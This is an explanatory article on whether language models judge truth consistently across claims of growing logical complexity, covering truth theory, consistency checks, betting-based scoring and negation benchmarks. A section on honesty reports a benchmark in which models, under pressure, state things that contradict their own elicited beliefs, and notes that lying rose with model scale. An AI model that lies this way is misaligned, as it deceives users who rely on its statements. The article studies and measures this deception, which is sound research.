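# Whether language models can track truth consistently across claims of increasing logical complexity

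## What would it mean for a model to track truth at every level of complexity?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers measure how often these models answer factual questions correctly, which is different from whether the answers are consistent with each other. For example, anyone who accepts that Paris is in France has to reject the claim that Paris is not in France, and has to accept that "Paris is in France" is true. Logicians have worked out rules for how the truth of complex claims depends on the truth of simple ones, and researchers can check a model's judgements against these rules as claims grow more complex.

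"Paris is in France" is an atomic claim because it has no logical parts. "Not", "and", "or" and "if" are connectives, "every" and "some" are quantifiers, and a claim that contains any of them is a compound claim. The words "is true" and "is false", applied to a claim, are truth predicates. A claim's truth level is the number of truth predicates stacked on it. The table below shows claims of increasing complexity built from the atomic claim.

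| Claim | Connectives and quantifiers | Truth level | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 0 | 0 | true |
| Paris is not in France. | 1 | 0 | false |
| Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain. | 1 | 0 | false |
| Some city is in France. | 1 | 0 | true |
| "Paris is in France" is true. | 0 | 1 | true |
| "'Paris is in France' is true" is false. | 0 | 2 | false |
| This claim is false. | 0 | no fixed level | disputed |

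Complexity grows in three separate ways. Extra connectives and quantifiers give a reader more steps to work through, but the claim is still about cities. A higher truth level changes the subject from cities to claims about cities. With circular reference, tracing what a claim depends on leads back to the claim itself, as with the liar sentence in the last row or two claims that refer to each other.

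The three kinds of complexity do not increase together. "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" has two connectives and a truth level of 0. Adding "is true" ten times to "Paris is in France" adds no connectives and does not change its truth value. The liar sentence is only four words long. A model could therefore handle long chains of "and" and "not" well but still make mistakes on a short claim about another claim, so a single score for "logical complexity" would hide such differences.

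### The rules that connect the levels

The basic rule for truth predicates comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (Tarski, 1944) starts from the example that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On the left, the quotation marks form a name for the sentence, which is then used on the right to talk about snow. Replacing the example with any claim P gives the T-schema: "P" is true if and only if P. Tarski regarded each instance as a partial definition of truth, covering one sentence, and required any full definition to imply all the instances. The schema lets a reader remove truth predicates one at a time.

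Compound claims need rules of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) gives them as axioms for the language of arithmetic. In plain words:

- "not P" is true if and only if P is not true;
- "P and Q" is true if and only if both P and Q are true;
- "P or Q" is true if and only if at least one of them is true;
- "every x is F" is true if and only if "x is F" holds of each thing in question;
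- "some x is F" is true if and only if "x is F" holds of at least one.

Logicians usually read "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", so the same rules apply to it, although "if" often means more than that in everyday English.

The quantifier rules are more complicated than they look, because "Some city is in France" is built from "x is in France", which is neither true nor false until x stands for something. Tarski therefore defined truth using a relation he called satisfaction. Paris satisfies "x is in France" and Rome does not, and the quantified claim is true because at least one city satisfies it. Where every object has a name, satisfaction isn't needed, and one can instead check instances such as "Paris is in France" one by one.

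Adding "is false" to the claim "'Paris is in France and Rome is not in Spain' is true" produces a new claim, which is true only if the original claim is not true. By the T-schema, the original claim is true exactly when Paris is in France and Rome is not in Spain. The rule for "and" splits this condition in two, and the rule for "not" reduces the second half to whether "Rome is in Spain" is true. The answer then depends only on geography. Since Paris is in France and Rome is not in Spain, the original claim is true and the new claim is false.

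The same descent works for any non-circular claim. Each rule replaces a claim with others that contain fewer connectives, quantifiers and truth predicates. That number cannot fall forever, so the process ends in atomic claims, or in conditions like "x is in France" applied to particular things. The facts that settle those also settle every claim above them, so two models that agreed on every atomic claim and followed the rules would have to agree on all the rest. Tarski drew the corresponding conclusion that his definition determines uniquely which sentences are true, because it requires every instance of the T-schema to hold.

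The argument assumes that every chain of references ends. To check "Ann's last remark is true", a reader has to find out what Ann said, and if her last remark was about this very claim, the search is circular. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, called a claim grounded when the search ends in claims that do not mention truth. He also described an infinite list in which each sentence attributes truth to the next one. Its sentences are ungrounded even though the list has no circle, but no finite set of test questions can contain one.

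The rules determine a sentence's truth value but don't always provide a way to find it. Verifying "every number is F" may take infinitely many checks, and Tarski pointed out that all but the most elementary mathematical theories leave some true sentences without a proof. A model can therefore respect the rules and still not know the answer. Also, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the instances of the T-schema do not on their own imply the general principle that a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are, even though anyone can derive the principle for each particular conjunction. Similarly, a thousand correct answers about particular conjunctions do not settle whether a model has anything like the general rule.

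### Tarski's hierarchy and ordinary English

Tarski restricted the T-schema. If a language can name its own sentences, contains the word "true" for them, and accepts every instance of the schema, then the liar sentence yields a contradiction under ordinary logic. Tarski called such languages semantically closed. He thought giving up ordinary logic was not even worth discussing, so he rejected semantically closed languages instead.

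His alternative uses two languages. The object language is the one under discussion, and the metalanguage contains the object language plus a truth predicate for it. Discussing truth in the metalanguage requires a third language, and so on upward. In Kripke's notation these languages are L0, L1, L2, ..., and each language after L0 has a truth predicate for the one before. L0 might contain "Paris is in France", L1 adds "true-in-L0", and L2 adds "true-in-L1". Nobody can write the liar sentence in any of them, because the truth predicate it would need is always one language higher.

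English has no such layers. Speakers use one word "true", without subscripts, even for claims that already contain it. Tarski conceded that his problem has no exact meaning for everyday language, since nobody can specify precisely what its sentences are or which of them one may assert. Kripke used an example from the Watergate scandal to answer the possible defense that speakers attach subscripts silently. In his example, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false. Dean cannot choose a subscript high enough to cover them, because he does not know the levels of Nixon's utterances.

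The problem is harder if Nixon asserts in turn that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each man means to include the other's remark, but in a hierarchy with fixed levels at most one of them can succeed, because a claim can only be about the truth of claims below it. Yet people can often work out whether such claims are true. If Dean has made one other remark about Watergate and it was true, then Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, then Dean's claim is true. Kripke concluded that the level of such a claim depends on what people have actually said and can't be determined from its wording alone.

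Some philosophers still defend hierarchies. In *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, Glanzberg (2012) argued that truth is a complicated property, which depends on what words refer to and on how sentences combine their parts. On his view, speakers grasp it implicitly, and each attempt to spell it out may capture only some of it, so we should expect a series of ever fuller truth predicates. His hierarchy differs from Tarski's in important respects, and he did not claim in that paper that hierarchies are unavoidable, only that ending up with one is no disaster. Dropping the levels also creates a problem for two natural rules, that "'P' is true" is true exactly when P is, and that "not P" is true exactly when P is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if both rules apply to all claims, they contradict each other even against a very weak background theory of sentences,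 so one must be given up.

Language models learn from ordinary text, which uses a single word "true" for every level, so it would be odd to expect them to observe Tarski's restriction. The choice between Tarski's hierarchy and Kripke's alternative makes no difference for the claims in most tests. When a chain of claims about other claims ends in plain facts, we can count the truth level directly, and both theories assign the same truth values.

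### Accuracy, consistency and honesty

A model can fail on such claims in accuracy, consistency or honesty. Accuracy is how often its judgements match the facts. Consistency is whether its judgements of related claims could all be correct together, whether or not they match the facts. Honesty is whether its answers match what it takes to be true. The four imaginary models below each respond to "Paris is in France" and its negation.

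| Model | Takes to be true | Says | Accurate? | Consistent? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris is in France | Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| B | Paris is not in France | Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |
| C | both claims | both claims | half the time | no | yes |
| D | Paris is in France | Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |

A perfectly accurate model is also consistent, because facts cannot conflict with one another. But a consistent model can be wrong about the world, as Model B is. Model C's two claims are inconsistent, so even someone who had never heard of Paris could tell that one of them must be wrong. Models B and D make identical statements, so someone who reads only those statements cannot tell B's sincere mistake from D's lie.

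Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if everything it states is true, undeluded if everything it believes is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Model B is honest but deluded. Evans and colleagues also see a danger in rewarding honesty alone. If training rewards a system both for stating a certain falsehood and for saying what it believes, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

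Separating B from D in practice requires eliciting the model's view when it has no reason to hide it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is built on this idea and has 1,500 examples, each with a proposition whose answer is known, a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, and neutral prompts about the same matter. The researchers asked the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, added two indirect questions. A second language model sorted every reply by the position it took. If the replies to these questions agreed, they counted as the model's belief. Accuracy measured whether the belief matched the known answer, and honesty measured whether the statement under pressure matched the belief.

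Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Highly capable models tended to be accurate more than 70% of the time, but among ten prominent models from early 2025 or before, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Some of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. Under these rules, a model can lie about a proposition only if it has a stable belief about it. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answered the neutral questions consistently more often, so they had more beliefs they could contradict. The label "lie" has some independent support. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of the pressured situation and asked about its earlier reply, its answer matched their label in 83.6% of the clear cases.

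### What counts as the model's judgement

The column "takes to be true" assumes that a model has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the quickest argument that models do have beliefs, which is that they know a great deal about the world and that knowing something involves believing it. The first premise is doubtful, because people can learn from a model that stores information without knowing anything. Models may also lack credences, or degrees of belief, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that every statement ascribing a credence to a model would then be mistaken.

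Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, left open whether models have beliefs and asked what would count as one. An economist can learn about a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would value one, but researchers can inspect every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore looked for an internal mark that separates true claims from false ones and that the model uses when generating text. They set four conditions, each of which a mark can meet to some degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence is thus part of what makes something a belief. On that view, the table may misdescribe Model C, which may have no belief about Paris. The MASK test would also score it as having none.

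Experimenters commonly take "the model judges P true" to mean one of three things they can measure. The simplest is the answer the model gives when asked. The second is the probability it assigns to each verdict. Before a model writes a word, it gives every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so an experimenter can compare the total for words like "True" with the total for words like "False". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses the gap between these totals as the model's certainty, and sets it to the maximum when the two likeliest words both belong to the same verdict. This measure is different from the confidence a model expresses when asked how sure it is, which is just more generated text. The third is the output of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to pick out true claims from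 the model's internal activity.

A model's answers, its probabilities and its internal states can differ sharply in how well they track truth. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, sets of premises with a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The other half differed from a correct conclusion by a single change of meaning, most often a reversal from positive to negative. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. Its probabilities separated the valid conclusions from the altered ones much better. The margin between YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A probe of the model's internal states scored 0.964 on kinds of argument that were not in the probe's training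 data.

Villuri and colleagues traced most of the loss to a bias towards YES. The margin was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it favoured YES for all of them. Changing only the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, a larger model of the same family, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe could add little. When Qwen3-8B could reply freely, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and its accuracy was 84.8%. Accuracy was 94.3% when the researchers allowed only those two words.

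These models are small, and they were asked to judge whether conclusions follow from premises, not whether statements about the world are true. But the case is directly relevant to consistency, because a model that answers YES to everything accepts both a claim and its negation. Its answers are as inconsistent as Model C's, though it may still assign a higher probability to the true claim in each pair than to the false one.

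## How can consistency be tested?

Researchers can test a model's consistency by asking it about logically related claims in separate conversations and checking whether the answers could all be true at once. They don't need an answer key, because they can spot a contradiction without knowing the facts.

Each question needs its own conversation because a model given all the questions at once can fit its answers to one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, for the probabilities of 14 related stock-market events. The inconsistency among its answers almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in a single query. Separate conversations also resemble normal use, in which different people independently ask a model related questions.

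Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) described the general form of such tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. People can verify how some questions are related, for example that one is the negation of the other. This relation constrains the correct answers, even if nobody knows them. If a model's answers violate the constraint, at least one of them is wrong. Fluri and colleagues wanted to evaluate systems that outperform people, so they began with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program whose evaluations of hard positions no human can grade. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning, but it changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

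If a model fails a consistency test, at least one of its answers must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Passing doesn't prove that any answer is true. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and who would still pass. Passing also doesn't prove that the model is consistent on claims outside the test, and no test can cover every claim.

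### The betting argument

Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 0.8 and "not A" a probability of 0.35. Exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but these sum to 1.15.

A bet shows why these probabilities are faulty whether or not A is true. Suppose a ticket on each claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who trusts the model will regard 0.80 as a fair price for the ticket on A and 0.35 for the ticket on "not A". Together the tickets cost 1.15, but exactly one of them will pay 1, so the buyer always loses 0.15. If the two probabilities had summed to less than 1, the person would lose by selling both tickets at those prices.

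A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities assigned to a finite set of claims allow no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution agrees with all of them. A search over all possible bets on the claims therefore finds any inconsistency among their probabilities.

The model's probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B also limit the probability it can consistently give "A and B". A conjunction cannot be more probable than either part, so the upper limit is 0.7. A is false with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.5, which makes the lower limit 0.5. The exact value depends on how A and B are related, and is 0.56 if they are independent. The model's 0.35 for "not A", however, implies 0.65 for A, which changes the range to 0.35 to 0.65. An answer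 of 0.68 for "A and B" would therefore be consistent with the model's answer about A but not with its answer about "not A".

### Scoring violations

Finding a Dutch book shows that a model's probabilities are inconsistent, but not how inconsistent they are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that the size of the loss doesn't measure this either, because the bettor can multiply all the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar solved this by limiting the total stake to 1 and computing the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee. They showed that this profit equals the smallest correction that makes the probabilities consistent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. For A and "not A" above, the profit is 0.075, and lowering both probabilities by 0.075 gives 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1.

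Fluri and colleagues used a simpler score for negation, the distance between the sum and 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, objected that this treats an error of a few points near 0 or 1 as no worse than the same error near 0.5. They imagined a bettor trading against a market whose payoffs are logarithmic. If p is the probability of a claim and q that of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

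−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is zero when p and q sum to 1. The table applies both scores to three pairs.

| Claim | Negation | Distance of the sum from 1 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.029 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 |

Paleka and colleagues counted any violation of 0.01 or more, so all three pairs fail. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong only if it exceeded 0.2, so none of the three would count as strong. Violation rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

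With that lenient threshold, GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs and 12.5% of paraphrase sets, while GPT-3.5-turbo had them on 52.6% and 30.8%, respectively. A third check used quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, and GPT-4 failed it in 16.0% of cases. The hardest check was Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A. GPT-4 failed it in 58.8% of cases, not much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which failed it in 68.6%.

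Paleka and colleagues extended the list to ten checks, including one for the limits on "A and B". OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check in 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and the "and" check in 24%. The "and" check is easier to pass because it allows a range of answers, while the negation check allows only one.

Newer models differ widely. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on next-day returns of individual stocks. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even 0.002 is far more than rounding could produce. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1 that searches the news before answering. Its average squared error on negation was 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about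 0.22 in every pair.

### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

Consistency tests are useful for forecasts because nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known. If consistent forecasters were also accurate, researchers could use consistency to estimate accuracy in advance. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Across the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar, the rank correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.91, meaning that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

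How closely consistency is related to forecasting accuracy depends on the consistency check. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The study tested few forecasters, and better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

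Making forecasts consistent may barely improve their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues used a purely mathematical correction to make GPT-5.1's forecasts consistent. This removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Reducing one kind of violation can also increase another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. These results don't show whether training on consistency works better.

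A model can also pass many checks by giving the same answer every time. In the table, "true" counts as a probability of 1 and "false" as 0.

| Claims in the check | Always "true" | Always "false" | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P; a paraphrase of P | passes | passes | passes |
| P; not P | fails | fails | passes |
| P; Q; P and Q | passes | passes | passes |
| P; "P" is true | passes | passes | passes |
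| P; "P" is false | fails | fails | passes |
| P; Q given P; P and Q | passes | passes | fails |

A model that always answers "false" passes any check whose claims could all be false together, such as P, Q and "P and Q", but fails a check on P and "not P". A model that always answers 50% fails the check that multiplies two probabilities, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks as they define them. The three it fails include the two that correlated most strongly with accuracy under the logarithmic score. A test that combines negation with conditional probabilities catches models that always answer "true", "false" or 50%.

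### Missing knowledge and faulty composition

Researchers also compare a model's answers about compound claims with the facts. If a model gives a wrong answer about "A and B", it may be wrong about A or B, or it may be right about both but combine them badly. To separate these two kinds of error, researchers can calculate how well the model would do if it combined its judgements perfectly.

Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of true atomic claims and 90% of false ones, and its errors are independent. It calls a conjunction true exactly when it judges both parts true. If each part is true half the time, independently of the other, there are three cases: both parts are true, only one is, or neither is.

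| Facts | Share of items | Correct answer | Chance that the model is right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both parts true | 1/4 | true | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2025 |
| one true, one false | 1/2 | false | 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91 | 0.4550 |
| both parts false | 1/4 | false | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 | 0.2475 |

When exactly one part is false, the model misjudges the conjunction only if it gets the true part right and the false part wrong. When both are false, it does so only if it gets both wrong. Adding the contributions from all the cases gives an expected accuracy of 90.5%. For an atomic accuracy of p, the expected accuracy is (1 + p²)/2.

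The expected accuracy on these conjunctions is higher than 81%, the chance of judging both parts correctly, because a mistake about one part often doesn't change the answer when the other is false. A model that scores 85% on them is therefore losing accuracy when it combines its judgements, even though 85% is only slightly below its 90% on single claims.

The 90.5% baseline assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on true and false claims. If the errors are not independent, a model that composes perfectly can score anywhere from 90% to 95%. If the model is right about all true claims but only 80% of false ones, its atomic accuracy is still 90%, but the baseline falls to 89%. A score slightly below 90.5% is therefore weak evidence of faulty composition, while a much lower score is strong evidence.

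A more direct method avoids these assumptions by comparing each compound answer with what the model's own answers about the parts imply. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) does this with probabilities. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them is either careful or careless. The model has to give the probability that the plant closes, the probability that this source is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct probability that the source is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A consistent model's direct answer for closure should match the result of the same calculation using its other three answers.

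Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap averaged 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than 2 percentage points for both. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent of the seven models, averaged 0.37. When the prompt included every number and the problem was a simple calculation, all seven were nearly consistent. The largest gaps came from conjunctions with purely verbal evidence, such as "most sources are careful".

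Potash also knew the correct probabilities, so he could see which answer was less accurate. Where the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where the gap was 0.1 or less. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart cannot both be near the truth. The calculation from the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of the cases with large gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Haiku. A user can therefore treat a large gap as a sign of error, but cannot tell from the gap which answer to keep.

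### Controls

Before blaming a model for an inconsistency, researchers have to rule out several other explanations.

Two questions that look like paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning, and then a model can answer them differently without being inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand. Such checks matter more as models improve, because faulty test items make up a larger share of the apparent inconsistencies that remain.

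**Balanced labels.** Only a quarter of the conjunctions in the example above are true, so a model that always answers "false" scores 75%. Using equal numbers of true and false conjunctions lowers its score to 50%. It also lowers the baseline for perfect composition from 90.5% to 87.3%, because a model that sometimes errs about the parts gets true conjunctions wrong more often than false ones. In tests that use probabilities, items whose answers are close to 0 or 1 cause a similar problem, because almost any model looks consistent on them. Potash kept the probabilities of his target claims between 0.1 and 0.9.

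People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Spain", so a model could separate the two by how familiar the wording is. Negation can reverse the pattern, since "Paris is not in Spain" is true but few people would write it. To control for this, researchers can choose true and false statements whose wording is about equally probable under a language model.

A twin is a control item with the same correct answer as the test item but without the feature being tested. For "'Paris is in France' is true", a twin could be "'Paris is in France' is an English sentence". Both are true and quote a claim, but only the test item contains a truth predicate. If a model fails on both, the quotation may be the problem. Researchers have also used twins to study circular claims. Andrews and Sarkar applied the same idea to whole sets of questions, comparing sets of equal size that differed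 in how tightly the events were connected. GPT-OSS-120B was less consistent on the tightly connected sets, a difference that the number of questions cannot explain.

**Unreadable answers.** Some replies contain no verdict or several numbers. Counting them as wrong lowers a model's accuracy, while leaving them out can raise it if they occur more often on hard questions. The same rule should apply to every model. Andrews and Sarkar repeated a query until the reply had the required format. Potash applied a set of rules in a fixed order to find the final number, and these rules changed the reading of 125 answers from Claude Haiku 5.5.

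**Repeated runs.** Models' wording is often partly random, so two answers can differ by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much inconsistency remained after allowing for the variation between them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, 0.26. For GLM, the remaining part was 0.11 and could have been zero, so averaging over several wordings would remove most of the inconsistency. For Gemini, it was 0.28, so asking again would not reduce the inconsistency.

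### Models with more than one view

All these tests compare answers from different conversations, so a critic can object that they assume a single set of beliefs behind the answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) suggest in *Is This Your Final Answer?* treating a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Each view assigns truth values to the atomic claims and is internally consistent, but different contexts bring out different views. A model might then accept A in one conversation and "not A" in another, even though no single view contains both.

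The objection is right that a failed test does not show that the model holds contradictory beliefs. But one of the answers is still wrong, and the user cannot know which view produced it. A fixed mixture of views also cannot explain every violation. Suppose that views on which A is true make up 70% of the mixture, whatever the question. Over many conversations, the model will accept A 70% of the time and "not A" 30% of the time, so the two shares sum to 1. Average probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.35 for "not A" sum to 1.15, which can happen only if asking about "not A" changes the mixture. The model's view then depends on how the question is asked, which is a defect in a source of information even if each view is flawless.

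Wu and colleagues measured how much a model's answers change when a neutral sentence on the same topic comes before the question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they told the model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers.

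Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, including models of the Llama and Mistral families, on six benchmarks. Answers that stayed stable when the context changed were more often correct. On arithmetic word problems, the stability score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.861 for self-consistency, the agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. On short factual questions, the figures were 0.823 and 0.792. On high-school statistics, the stability score did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.597. The models' own statements of confidence had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54 on all six benchmarks. Models also gave stable but wrong answers to some questions, many of them in statistics, and changing the context cannot reveal these errors.

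Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested consistency across related facts. They used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from 2025, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. To predict which answers would stay correct, they also asked about an average of eight neighbouring facts per question, such as other stages of a person's career. Their neighbourhood score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. If a model always answers the main question correctly and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

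In tests with fabricated peer opinions, all four open models kept their correct answers more often for facts with high neighbourhood scores. The table compares the top and bottom 35%, ranked by that score, of the facts each model at first answered perfectly.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, high scores | Fall in accuracy, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 28.8% |
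| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Xu and colleagues computed accuracy only from replies that named an answer and reported the share of such replies separately. This was necessary because the Thinking model often declined to answer when a fact had a low score.

The neighbourhood consistency score counts correct answers rather than measuring logical consistency, so it needs an answer key, and a model with a false but coherent picture of someone's career would score zero. The misleading context also differs from the neutral sentences of Wu and colleagues. Agreement among several speakers is some evidence for their answer, so a model that changes its answer in response may be giving that evidence too much weight without contradicting itself.

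## Do models treat negation, "and" and "or" consistently?

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that early language models such as BERT largely ignored the word "not". When given "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", the models filled both blanks with nearly the same words.

Later models could still contradict themselves over a single "not". *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. The first answer is correct, so missing knowledge is not an obvious explanation. The model may have ignored the "not", or it may always answer "true". Telling these explanations apart requires many questions in several wordings.

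### Checking facts joined by "and" and "or"

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) uses questions built from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "is in" and "France". The researchers asked models whether single facts were true and whether combinations of facts with "and" and "or" were true. They also compared answers with and without related facts from the graph in the prompt, which helps separate faulty logic from missing knowledge.

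Like Potash's method, their consistency score compares a model's answer about a compound claim with its own answers about the parts. Suppose a model correctly accepts "Paris is in France" and wrongly accepts "Rome is in Spain". Accepting "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" would then be wrong but consistent, while rejecting it would be right but inconsistent. A model can therefore gain accuracy on compound claims while losing consistency.

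Ghosh and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, including Llama-2-70B and GPT-4o, and found that they lacked logical consistency, especially on more complex queries. Further training, or fine-tuning, on example questions with their correct answers made models more consistent. But correct answers cannot conflict, so any training that makes a model more accurate on these questions will tend to make it more consistent on them too. The improvement therefore does not show that the models learned the rules for "and" and "or" in general.

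The study's results for negation need more careful interpretation, because most of its negations don't contain the word "not". The researchers instead replaced the object of a fact, which would turn "Paris is in France" into "Paris is in Spain", so a model could pass this test even if it ignores "not". The test can also penalize consistent answers, since a model that places Paris in Germany would fail for rejecting both claims. Ghosh and colleagues used negations with "not" only in smaller tests.

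### Inferences with "probably" and "might"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tests worded negation much more thoroughly. It uses 14,320 short prompts, each with one or two premises and a yes-or-no question about a conclusion. For example, "Ann will probably be at the party" implies that she might be there, but not that she is certain to be there. The prompts cover 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid.

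The 29 models ranged from the tiny Gemma 3 270M to Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were closed, and the rest were open, mostly from the Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama families. Hasan and colleagues wanted direct answers, so they switched off thinking in Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 and set GPT-OSS to its lowest reasoning level.

They asked about each conclusion in five affirmative forms and five negated ones. The table shows the accuracy of all 29 models together.

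| Affirmative form | Accuracy | Negated form | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that ...? | 71.0% | Is it false that ...? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that ...? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that ...? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that ...? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that ...? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that ...? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that ...? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that ...? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that ...? | 29.2% |

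Scores on the affirmative forms differed by less than 4 points, so the models handled "true", "correct" and "valid" about equally well. They did worse on every negated form, and they answered "Does it not follow that ...?" wrong far more often than they would have by guessing.

Hasan and colleagues tested whether the wording of the negation mattered. They kept the conclusions the same but replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", as in "Is it not correct that ...?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that ...?". Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%, and some of the strongest models had the largest falls, as the next table shows.

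| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 0.642 |
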